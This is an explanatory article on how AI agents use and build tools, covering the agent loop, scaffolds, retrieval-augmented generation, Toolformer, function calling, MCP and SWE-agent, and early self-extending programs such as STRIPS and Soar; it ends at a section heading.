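# AI agents that build their own tools and skills: origins, and the contrast with fixed tool use

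## Language models, agents and the software around them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next command. What an agent can do depends on the model and on the programs it can run, the documents it can search and the instructions it follows. Until about 2023, people wrote nearly all of these programs, documents and instructions. Since then, agents have begun to write some of them, in program code or plain English, and store them for later tasks.

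### What a language model does

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a language model as a function, a learned mapping from a context, which may include text, images or video, to an output. With text, the function works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Software converts the input into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so anything that should affect the next answer has to be in the next input.

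The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output for a given input. A developer sets them in training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so they hold no knowledge from after the training data end. The American company Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.1* on 1 September 2026, but its training data end in June 2026, so the model can't use its weights to answer a question about something that happened that August.

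Newer information has to come in through the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. The largest Claude models have a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels. Everything in the call takes up room, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, the descriptions of available tools and whatever those tools return. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls "context rot", so even a large window requires choosing what to include.

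### Why knowledge in weights is costly to update

Training a language model from scratch takes so much computation that no developer would repeat it just to add a week's news. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a planned budget of roughly 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 processors, or about 860,000 processor-hours, for a Korean model with 688 billion weights.

It is cheaper to keep training the finished model on newer text, and this works fairly well for large batches. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six openly available models of 1 to 8 billion weights and trained them further on web pages from after each model's cutoff date, in batches of 6 billion and 40 billion tokens. Five of the six got better at questions about news from after the cutoff. Their average scores on thirteen general tests changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale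 from 0 to 1. For OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most, 25.3% of the true-or-false questions about recent events went from wrong to right, but 13.1% went from right to wrong. Some of these changes are presumably due to guessing, since each question has only two possible answers.

Small, targeted changes to a model's weights work less well. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one at a time. A typical fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training for each fact repeated a single sentence, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the last one. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%, but its average score on unrelated questions in mathematics, general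 knowledge and formatting fell from 81% to 62%.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried putting the fact in the prompt without changing the weights. The model then answered 91% of questions correctly under more lenient grading. Under the strict grading, and with a separate set of invented facts, it correctly answered 83% of the questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge.

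Changing one fact can also damage others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on false replacements, such as Lyon being the capital of France, then asked about facts connected to the altered one through shared people, places or things. A little over a third of the models' answers about these connected facts went from right to wrong. The damage was greatest for facts whose answers many other facts refer to. In both experiments, most or all of the new facts contradicted what the model had already learned. This is harder than adding new, true information, so the figures probably overstate the damage from an ordinary update.

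Changing a model's weights suits large, occasional updates by someone with the hardware. A single fact, or a procedure that recently worked, is easier to keep outside the model and add to the input when a task needs it. Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument in *Augmented Language Models*, when context windows were much smaller. They traced many of the models' errors to reliance on one set of weights and a limited context, and surveyed ways to compensate with external documents and programs.

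### The agent loop

A model on its own can only produce output. It becomes useful for longer work when software around it acts on that output and returns the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI:

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
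2. The model produces an output from that prompt.
3. If the output contains a tool call, meaning a request to run a named program with certain arguments, the software runs the program, appends the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2.
4. If the output is a message to the user with no tool call in it, the loop ends.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Before the request, Codex adds which folders it may write to, which folder it is in, and which command-line program the user has. The model first outputs brief reasoning and a call to a tool named "shell", with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of the file. Codex runs the command and appends the call and the printed text to the prompt, so the model has the README in its input for the first time. Changing the file takes at least one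 more call, which goes through the same steps. The loop ends with a message from the model that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and a new round begins with the whole earlier exchange in the prompt.

Each pass through the loop sends the entire conversation again, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier work, but it can do this only where the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. Changing the tool list partway through a task prevents this reuse, so an agent that adds a new tool to its list requires extra computation. The agent can avoid this by saving the tool as a script on disk and running it through the shell tool it already has, which leaves the list unchanged.

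Definitions of an agent differ on whether the loop is required. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats it as essential and calls a system that answers once and stops a generator. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* counts such a system as a limiting case of an agent. The two papers use the word differently but describe the same machinery.

### The scaffold and its parts

The software around the model is the scaffold, or harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts the relation in a short formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", and counts as harness all the code, configuration and control logic outside the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of agents that improve themselves, prefer "scaffold" because it suggests a structure that one can alter. They write the agent as a pair:

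A = (θ, Σ), where Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which has four parts. Each symbol corresponds to something quite ordinary in a working agent:

- θ is the set of weights, for instance the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3. Replacing one model with another changes θ and can leave the scaffold as it is.
- p is the prompts, the standing instructions that come before any request. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, loads a system prompt on behaviour, tool use and formatting at the start of every session. It takes up 4,200 tokens in the company's own illustration.
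- m is memory. Claude Code has a file named MEMORY.md for notes from earlier sessions, such as build commands, patterns in the code and mistakes to avoid. At the start of a session the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first. Ren and colleagues count such rules for reading and updating the notes as part of m too.
- T is the set of tools, together with the way to call them. The entry for the Codex shell tool consists of a name, a short description and a list of arguments, among them the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.
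- g is the remaining control logic. In Codex this includes a rule for long conversations: once the number of tokens passes a threshold, the software replaces the conversation with a shorter version and carries on from there. Safety limits also belong to g, as do rules that route work between models.

The parts are less distinct than the notation suggests, because much of p, m and T reaches the model as text in the same prompt. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, builds its system prompt from modules for identity, memory, tool guidance, the running environment, rules of behaviour and skills. A line of advice could go in almost any of them. The symbols are most useful for tracking what changes from one version of an agent to the next.

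### Passing state and lasting change

Ren and colleagues treat the state of the current task, X, as separate from the pair (θ, Σ). X consists of the conversation so far, intermediate plans and short-term notes. The agent's behaviour is π(a | X), the probability that it takes action a next given X, and the form of π depends on both θ and Σ. The software normally discards X when the task ends. An agent may therefore correct itself many times within one task, rewriting a script after each error message until it runs, and still begin the next task with θ and Σ unchanged.

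The README task does not change the agent that handles the next request. The file contents that the shell tool returned are part of X and disappear with the conversation. The new diagram outlasts the conversation, but it is a change to the user's project. If an agent in Claude Code instead writes a line in MEMORY.md about the command that starts the project's tests, it is also writing text to a file, but the scaffold loads that file at the start of later sessions. The agent has therefore altered m and may act differently in those sessions.

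Ren and colleagues express a lasting change of this kind, with the weights held constant, as an update from one version of the scaffold to the next. In slightly shortened form:

Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ, E), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

E is anything the agent's runs produce that is relevant to the change, such as the outcome of a task, a criticism or a proposed edit. U is the step that turns E into a new scaffold, and it may take earlier versions into account. A later update can still undo a lasting change. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, and more dependent on context. Changes to the weights take more computation and affect the model's behaviour generally.

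### Extensions and who writes them

An extension is anything added to the scaffold that lets the agent do more, or do the same work more cheaply or reliably. One common kind is a tool, a program outside the model that the model runs by writing a call with arguments. Mialon and colleagues used the term both for tools that fetch information and for tools that act on the world, such as a robotic arm. Retrieval means fetching stored text and putting it in the model's input. A skill file is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it judges the folder useful. A library stores tools or skills that agents have built, for use in later tasks. Ren and colleagues use "skill" more broadly, for any named change to an agent's configuration that the agent keeps and reuses, which may be a tool, a prompt, a memory entry, control logic or even weights.

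People have written most tools and skill files. For example, engineers designed the Codex shell tool, and the agent uses it unchanged. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) compares such human-designed infrastructure with the code and other artifacts that agents write, which can reshape the working environment to suit the task. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, both kinds of tool add an entry to Σ and leave θ unchanged. In practice, a person who writes a tool usually knows what it is for and has tested it. An agent needs further model calls to establish what its tool is for and whether it works, and if it stores a faulty tool, the fault carries over to later tasks. However, an agent can write a tool as soon as a task needs one, even when no engineer is available.

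## Extensions built by people: retrieval, tools and software interfaces

Human-designed tools such as the Codex shell tool go back to research from 2020 to early 2023. The models in that research were far weaker than current ones, so their scores are of historical interest, but agents still use most of the designs. The earliest design gives a model text to read before it answers.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

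In 2020, researchers had two main ways to build a system that answers factual questions. One relied on what a language model had stored in its weights, and the other searched documents and copied out a phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two in a system called RAG. It finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a language model, which writes the answer.

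The passages come from Wikipedia, which Lewis and colleagues cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. One neural network converts each passage z into a vector, a list of numbers, and another converts the question x into a vector of the same length. The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The higher the total, the higher the probability p(z|x) that it assigns to the passage. BART, a language model with 400 million weights, then reads the question together with each of the top passages, five or ten of them during training, and for each passage it gives a probability p(y|x,z) to a possible answer y. The system adds these up, counting the best-matching passages most:

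p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), summed over the retrieved passages z

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the retriever returns three passages with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 with the first passage, 0.3 with the second and 0.1 with the third, so the total for "Canberra" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58. "Sydney" gets 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, for a total of 0.26. "Canberra" has the higher total, although "Sydney" was more probable with the second and third passages.

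This version, RAG-Sequence, scores a whole answer against one passage at a time. A second version, RAG-Token, repeats the sum for every token, so one answer can combine several passages. Suppose there are two passages with probability 0.5 each and an answer of two tokens. The first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence then gives the answer a probability of 0.09, and RAG-Token gives it 0.25. In one test, when writing a quiz clue about Hemingway, the system relied mainly on one passage for the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another for *A Farewell to Arms*.

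On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG-Sequence gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion weights and no access to documents. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, which a system that only copies phrases from the passages can't do.

Lewis and colleagues did train some of the weights, those of BART and of the network that reads the question, but they could then update the system's knowledge without more training by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. To test this, they listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the years did not match, accuracy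 fell to 12% or less, so the answers came mostly from the documents.

### When retrieval beats memory in the weights

Documents help most with facts that few people write about. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested this with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from the Wikidata database, on topics such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The paper measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights answered about 15% correctly, and GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, answered 19%. Larger models had mainly learned more about popular subjects.

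The retrieval method was simpler than RAG's. An existing search system found one Wikipedia paragraph, and the software put it in the prompt before the question, without changing the model's weights. With retrieval, a model with 2.7 billion weights did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without it.

Retrieval also improved GPT-3's accuracy, but only by 7 percentage points. The retrieved paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of all questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. Search quality explains most of the difference between the two outcomes. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it did harm. GPT-3 could often answer questions about popular subjects without retrieval, so a misleading paragraph could only replace a right answer with a wrong one.

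*When Not to Trust Language Models* proposed searching only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of question. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained much less, because they stored so little factual knowledge that searching was nearly always the better choice. The questions came from templates, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to questions people ask in practice.

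### WebGPT: a model that operates a browser

In RAG, the system searches once for every question, and the language model does not control the search. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 that control. They built a text-only web browser with a short list of commands: run a search on Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop. At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the text at the current position on the page, and it outputs one command. The summary is its only record of earlier steps. Once the model stops browsing, it receives the question and the quoted passages and writes an answer with references.

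GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it had never seen the command format. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better, and used most of these to train a second model that scores answers.

The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Much of this came from the selection step. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The results reflect extra computation and human feedback as well as access to the web.

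### MRKL and TALM: from one tool to many

A browser helps a language model look up facts but not do arithmetic. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed connecting the model to any number of specialised modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a company database. A small neural network, called the router, sends each request to the most suitable module, or to the general language model if none fits. Because the modules are independent, an engineer who adds one has to retrain only the router.

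A calculator needs exact numbers and an operation, but people can phrase a sum in many ways. Karpas and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs trained a model with 7 billion weights to extract the numbers and the operation from a question. They trained it only on one-digit sums, yet the system correctly answered all addition questions with numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3 without a calculator had scored 80% on three-digit addition and 9% on five-digit addition. The calculator made no mistakes, so any error came from passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

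*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), built at Google, replaced the separate router with the language model itself. The question, tool call, result and answer form a single line of text. In the paper's example, the question is how hot it will get in New York today. The model writes the name of a weather tool and the region "NYC", followed by a marker that requests the result. Software detects the marker, runs the tool and appends the forecast, which includes a high of 20 °C. The model then writes the answer. Any program that takes text and returns text can serve as a tool in this format.

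Teaching the model to do this took few human examples. Parisi and colleagues started with 150 demonstrations of a search tool and let the trained model attempt thousands of other questions whose answers they knew. They added each attempt that led to the right answer to the training examples and trained the model again. After two rounds, a model with 220 million weights and the search tool did better on Natural Questions than one with 3 billion weights and no tool. The search tool had an advantage, however, because it covered only the Wikipedia extracts that came with the dataset, which had been chosen for containing the answers.

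### PAL: the model writes a program

MRKL and TALM pass a calculation to a tool, but the model still has to work out a whole formula in one step. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) has the model write a short Python program instead. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes lines that store these numbers under descriptive names, multiply the price by the number of bagels and subtract the total from 23. The Python interpreter, the software that runs the program, then calculates the answer, 8.

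Gao and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that shares its name with the later agent. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Codex solved 72.0% by writing programs and 65.6% when it reasoned in words and did its own arithmetic. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a number of up to seven digits, it solved 61.2% with programs and 23.1% without. They examined 25 of the problems in both versions, and in 16 of them the model's reasoning in words was nearly the same for small and large numbers, so its plan was usually sound and the mistakes were in the arithmetic.

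On the original problems, the advantage of programs over reasoning in words shrinks with more computation. When both methods produced 40 answers and took the most common one, programs solved 80.4% of the problems and reasoning in words solved 78.0%. A calculator alone also gave a smaller benefit. In results compiled by Mialon and colleagues, adding one to reasoning in words raised the same model's GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%.

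The model writes the programs itself, but the system discards each one after use and starts the next problem from the same prompt. The interpreter is the fixed extension.

### ReAct: reasoning between actions

PAL runs its program once, at the end, so the model can't change its plan in light of the result. *ReAct* (2022) describes a method that alternates between reasoning and tool use. If A is the set of actions that an agent can take, such as a search, ReAct enlarges it to

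 = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. The agent can therefore choose to write a thought as its next step. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it becomes part of the input for the step after it. In the notation of *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which reviews the method, a thought â turns the context c into (c, â).

To answer factual questions, the agent can search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Suppose the question is in which country the author of *The Sun Also Rises* was born. The model writes that it first needs to know the author, searches for the novel, and finds that Ernest Hemingway wrote it. It then writes that it needs his birthplace, searches for his page, finds that he was born in Illinois, and finishes with "United States". The second search depends on the result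 of the first, so nobody could have written it in advance.

People write the examples that show a model how to alternate thoughts and actions, typing their own thoughts above each action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that most of the method's success at planning comes from these examples rather than from the alternation. In tests that included AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the results. The criticism is serious for the models and prompts of that period, but it matters less for an agent like today's Codex, which also reasons between tool calls but works from instructions and tool descriptions instead of solved examples.

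### Toolformer: learning when a call is useful

All these systems needed people to show the model when to use a tool, or needed questions with known answers. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, looked for a signal in ordinary text. A call is useful, on their definition, if its result makes the words that follow easier to predict. They applied this to GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. The procedure has four steps:

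1. With a handful of human-written examples for each tool in its prompt, the model reads web pages and proposes calls at the places where it considers one likely.
2. Software runs every proposed call and records the result.
3. A filter removes the calls that don't help with prediction.
4. The researchers insert the remaining calls and results into the web pages and train the model on them.

The filter compares prediction losses. For a call c with result r at position i, the loss is

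L(prefix) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | prefix, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens from position i onwards, and the prefix is what the model sees before the text. A low loss means that the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that really came next. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so the result has to help almost at once. The filter uses two quantities:

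L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)

The filter keeps the call only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the researchers set for each tool. The comparison includes the call without a result because a well-phrased question can itself contain a hint. Otherwise, the filter might count help from the call's wording as help from the tool.

One of the web pages compares the temperature of Venus, 735 K, with an expected 499 K, and states that the first is 1.47 times the second. The model proposed dividing 735 by 499 just before the figure, and the calculator returned 1.47. To see how the rule works, treat "1.47" as one token and suppose that the call changes nothing else. Let the model give this token a probability of 0.01 with no call, 0.02 with the call but no result, and 0.9 with both. The negative natural logarithms are 4.61, 3.91 and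 0.11. The smaller of the first two is 3.91, and the first token has a weight of 1/3, so

L⁻ − L⁺ = (3.91 − 0.11) / 3 ≈ 1.27

A threshold of 1.0 keeps the call, and one of 2.0 removes it. These probabilities are invented, but the call's real score was close, at 1.59.

The rule sometimes scores an irrelevant result above a relevant one. A search for "Fast train success", prompted by a line of advertising, returned a note about a 1971 pop single and scored 0.92. A relevant calendar call, which gave the date of an Easter egg hunt, scored only 0.33.

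Toolformer solved 40.4% of the simple mathematics problems in the ASDiv set, against 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. With its tools switched off, Toolformer still scored 14.8%, so a small part of the gain came from the training itself. GPT-3 remained better at general-knowledge questions, where Toolformer could search only once and couldn't rephrase a poor query. Toolformer also couldn't pass the result of one tool to another, because its training examples contained only independent calls. In experiments with smaller models, tools made little difference below about 775 million weights.

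The model chose its own training examples, but people had supplied all five tools, and it could not add a sixth.

### "Augmented language models"

By early 2023, retrieval, calculators, browsers and Python interpreters each had a separate body of research. Mialon and colleagues grouped them under the name "augmented language models". They argued that all these additions help the model predict the next token by putting useful information in its context. Retrieved passages, program outputs and written reasoning steps all enter the context as text.

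Researchers call a model's weights, or parameters, its "parametric" memory. Lewis and colleagues called their collection of Wikipedia passages "non-parametric" memory because it held knowledge outside the weights. Mialon and colleagues later extended the term "non-parametric" to any outside module, even one that holds no knowledge, such as a calculator. A model that delegates abilities like multiplication to separate programs might need fewer weights, and engineers could replace a module without retraining the model.

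The mathematics shows the connection. If c stands for a possible tool call, the probability of the next token becomes

p(next token) = Σ p(c) · p(next token | c)

given the text so far. This is the RAG formula with tool calls in place of passages. RAG can compute its sum because it retrieves only a limited number of passages. The number of possible tool calls is practically unlimited, so a system picks one call, runs it and continues.

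Mialon and colleagues pointed out that a model calls tools that act on the world the same way it calls tools that fetch information, but mistakes with tools that act may do harm before anyone has checked them. They also noted that most of the systems relied on human examples or feedback, which might not scale to many more tools. They left open how a model could acquire useful extensions without such human input.

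### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Each of these research systems had its own format for calls, and a developer who wanted to use a new tool had to train a model or write examples. OpenAI removed most of that work in June 2023, when it added function calling to its programming interface. A developer sends the model the user's request and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and arguments, like the entry for the Codex shell tool. If the model selects a function, it returns the function's name and arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For the New York forecast, that might be the name `get_weather` and the argument `{"region": "NYC"}`. The developer's software runs the function and sends the result back to the model.

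This is TALM's exchange in a standard form, except that OpenAI had trained its models to call functions in general, so a new function needed only a description. Other companies adopted similar formats.

Function calling standardised how a model requests a tool, but developers still had to connect each application to each service separately. Five applications and twenty services could require 100 connections. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to reduce this number. The owner of a service, such as a calendar or a database, runs a small program called an MCP server. A client in the application requests the list of tools from the server, passes their descriptions to the model and forwards the model's calls. Each application and each service then needs to support the protocol only once, which takes 25 implementations instead of 100 connections. Servers can also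 provide documents and ready-made prompts, so retrieval can use the same connection.

OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in 2025. In December of that year, about a year after the protocol's release, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had set up the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

### SWE-agent: tools designed for a model

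A standard format still leaves developers to decide which tools an agent should have. SWE-agent, a 2024 Princeton project, treated that decision as a separate design problem. Its agent had to fix reported faults in real software projects. An agent can do this through an ordinary command line, but that interface suits people, who can skim a long file and notice a misplaced bracket. SWE-agent instead used an "agent-computer interface", a small set of commands designed around the behavior and limits of a language model.

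The command that opens a file shows about 100 lines at a time, with line numbers, so that a long file doesn't fill the context window. The search commands return short lists, and if there are too many matches, the agent gets a message to narrow the search. To change a file, the agent gives a range of line numbers and the replacement text. A program then checks the result for syntax errors. If it finds any, it rejects the edit and shows the agent what went wrong. When a command runs without printing anything, the agent gets a short confirmation, because a model can misread an empty result.

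People made each of these changes to the interface after watching a model fail. The agent used the commands without changing them.

### What a fixed set does well, and where it fails

People can inspect a fixed set of tools before anyone uses it. WebGPT's browser is an extreme case because it accepts only a listed set of commands. The software counts any other output as a step but otherwise ignores it, so a reviewer can read the list and know everything the agent can do. Reviewers can't get the same assurance from a command line or a Python interpreter, because one fixed tool can run an endless variety of programs. They also get less assurance from an MCP server, because its owner can change the tools after the agent's developer has approved them.

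A fixed tool also behaves the same way each time, which makes faults easier to trace. When a MRKL system gave a wrong sum, Karpas and colleagues knew the error was not in the calculator and could check how the model had read the question.

A fixed set of tools fails most clearly when a task needs a tool that nobody has provided. In one early experiment described by Mialon and colleagues, a model planned household tasks, such as making breakfast, in a simulated home. It often proposed steps that the simulation didn't allow, so the researchers replaced each one with the permitted action whose wording was most similar. More of the plans then ran, but steps with no close equivalent still couldn't be carried out.

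A model may also fail to notice that it lacks a tool or information it needs. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) built 1,749 test cases from 906 tools. Some cases made a necessary tool unavailable, and others left necessary information out of the request. All the models they tested except Claude had difficulty recognising that something was missing. Letting the model ask a person for help worked better for vague requests than for unavailable tools, and a person could rarely replace a complex tool.

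A system can have the right tool and still fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Karpas and colleagues trained their calculator system on questions with numbers in digits, such as "58 plus 12", and tested it on numbers in words, such as "twenty seven plus thirteen". Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.6%. Training on words instead gave 98.7% on digits, so the problem was easy to fix once someone had thought of it. A system trained only on addition handled subtraction and multiplication well but got fewer than half of the division questions right.

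Closing such gaps takes human work, and the amount has varied widely. WebGPT required thousands of demonstrations for a single browser. Schick and colleagues needed only a few examples per tool, but they had to process more than a million documents to obtain a few thousand useful calculator calls. With function calling, a developer can add a tool by writing a description and the program behind it. For an unusual task, though, a person still has to see the need, write the code and test it before the agent can continue.

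## Earlier programs that extended themselves

Programs have stored and reused their own procedures since at least the early 1970s. The early ones worked without language models, in small artificial worlds that people had described in logic or code. Current agents use several of the same methods. Researchers found early on that a growing store of learned procedures can make a program slower, and this problem has also reappeared in current agents.

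### STRIPS: saving a plan as a new action

STRIPS planned the movements of Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. Engineers programmed the basic actions and described each one to STRIPS by its preconditions, the facts it makes false and the facts it makes true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, use a small example with two actions:

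| Action | Preconditions | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, r1, r2): go through door d | The robot is in r1, and d connects r1 and r2 | The robot's old location | The robot is in r2 |
| PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2): push box b through door d | The robot and b are in r1, and d connects r1 and r2 | The old locations of both | The robot and b are in r2 |

The robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the two. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backwards:

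1. No box is in R1, so STRIPS looks for an action that would put one there and finds PUSHTHRU.
2. To push BOX1 into R1, the robot must be in R2 with the box. It isn't, so getting there becomes a subgoal.
3. GOTHRU would put the robot in R2, and its preconditions already hold.
4. The plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1).

The plan is useful only for fetching the same box through the same door. Replacing each name with a variable would not be a safe way to generalise it. For example, if the robot had a special action that pushed boxes only from R2 to R1, R2 would have to stay in the plan. This replacement would also miss that R1 has two roles, as the room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up.

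STRIPS therefore gives every occurrence of a name its own variable. It then repeats its original proofs that the preconditions held, and merges two variables only where a proof needs them to be the same. The robot has to enter the room that contains the box, but it doesn't have to return to the room it came from. The general plan is

GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2), PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)

With this plan, the robot can enter a neighbouring room and push any box there into a third room. Fikes and colleagues called such a stored plan a macro-operator, and STRIPS could use it in later plans like a basic action. Some general plans needed an extra condition. For instance, in a plan for pushing two boxes to two places, STRIPS could choose the same box twice and conclude that it was in both places at once, so the stored version makes an exception for that case.

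STRIPS stored each plan in a table that showed which step supplied the facts that each later step needed, so it could extract part of a plan. In one example, a goal needs only three steps of a seven-step plan, and the table shows which four to drop. The software that controlled the robot used the same table when something went wrong. In one experiment, the robot found a box blocking the door to its target room. The software kept the same general plan but chose different doors, sending the robot through another room.

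Fikes and colleagues ran five problems in sequence, with and without stored plans. The times are in minutes and seconds on a computer of the period:

| Problem | Time without stored plans | Time with stored plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then go to the next room | 3:05 | 3:05 |
| 2. The same with other boxes, starting one room away | 9:42 | 3:54 |
| 3. Cross a room and pass through a closed door | 7:03 | 6:34 |
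| 4. Push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 |
| 5. Cross two rooms, opening a door on the way, then push together two pairs of boxes | No solution | 9:13 |

The two times for the first problem are equal because STRIPS had not stored anything yet. The fifth plan has 11 steps and combines the stored plans from problems 3 and 4. Fikes and colleagues designed the sequence of problems to show how stored plans could help, so it doesn't indicate how often stored plans would help with an arbitrary series of tasks.

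When a new plan contained an older one, STRIPS deleted the older one, and only two of the five plans remained at the end. Fikes and colleagues warned that a system that learns plans must also delete some, or it will accumulate too many to handle. They suggested deleting plans that were rarely useful but did not test this.

### Soar: turning solved subgoals into rules

Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s, stored its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how it added new ones. When the existing rules didn't settle a decision, Soar set itself a subgoal to resolve the impasse, usually by searching through the options. Once it had an answer, it created a new rule, called a chunk, that would give the answer directly next time. The chunk's "if" part contained the facts that existed before the subgoal and that Soar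 examined while working on it, and the "then" part contained the result.

Their example is the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a frame of nine cells. The first aim is to move the empty cell from the middle of the left side to the centre. Tile 8 is in the centre, and it is one of three tiles that could slide into the empty cell. Soar has no rule for choosing among them, so it sets up a subgoal, tries sliding tile 8 to the left and finds that the empty cell is now in the centre. It then stores a rule that marks a move as successful if the move brings the empty cell to its target and every tile that matters at this stage is in place. Soar never examined the number on the tile, so the rule doesn't mention tile 8 and also works with any other tile in the centre.

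So how general a chunk is depends on how people have represented the problem. Another Eight Puzzle program of the time kept a list of positions in order of tile number. With that format, Soar would have to use a tile's number to look up its position, so its rules would apply only to particular tiles. Searching dead ends can also make a chunk too narrow, because Soar may include facts it examined there that had nothing to do with the solution.

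By default, Soar created a chunk every time it completed a subgoal, without estimating whether the chunk would be worth having. Some chunks took a lot of computation to check. Laird and colleagues describe a chunk with seven nearly identical conditions, each of which could match any of seven facts, allowing 7! = 5,040 combinations. They avoided this by merging the seven conditions into one, which matches each fact separately. This reduced the computation needed to check individual chunks but did not limit how many Soar accumulated.

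### The utility problem

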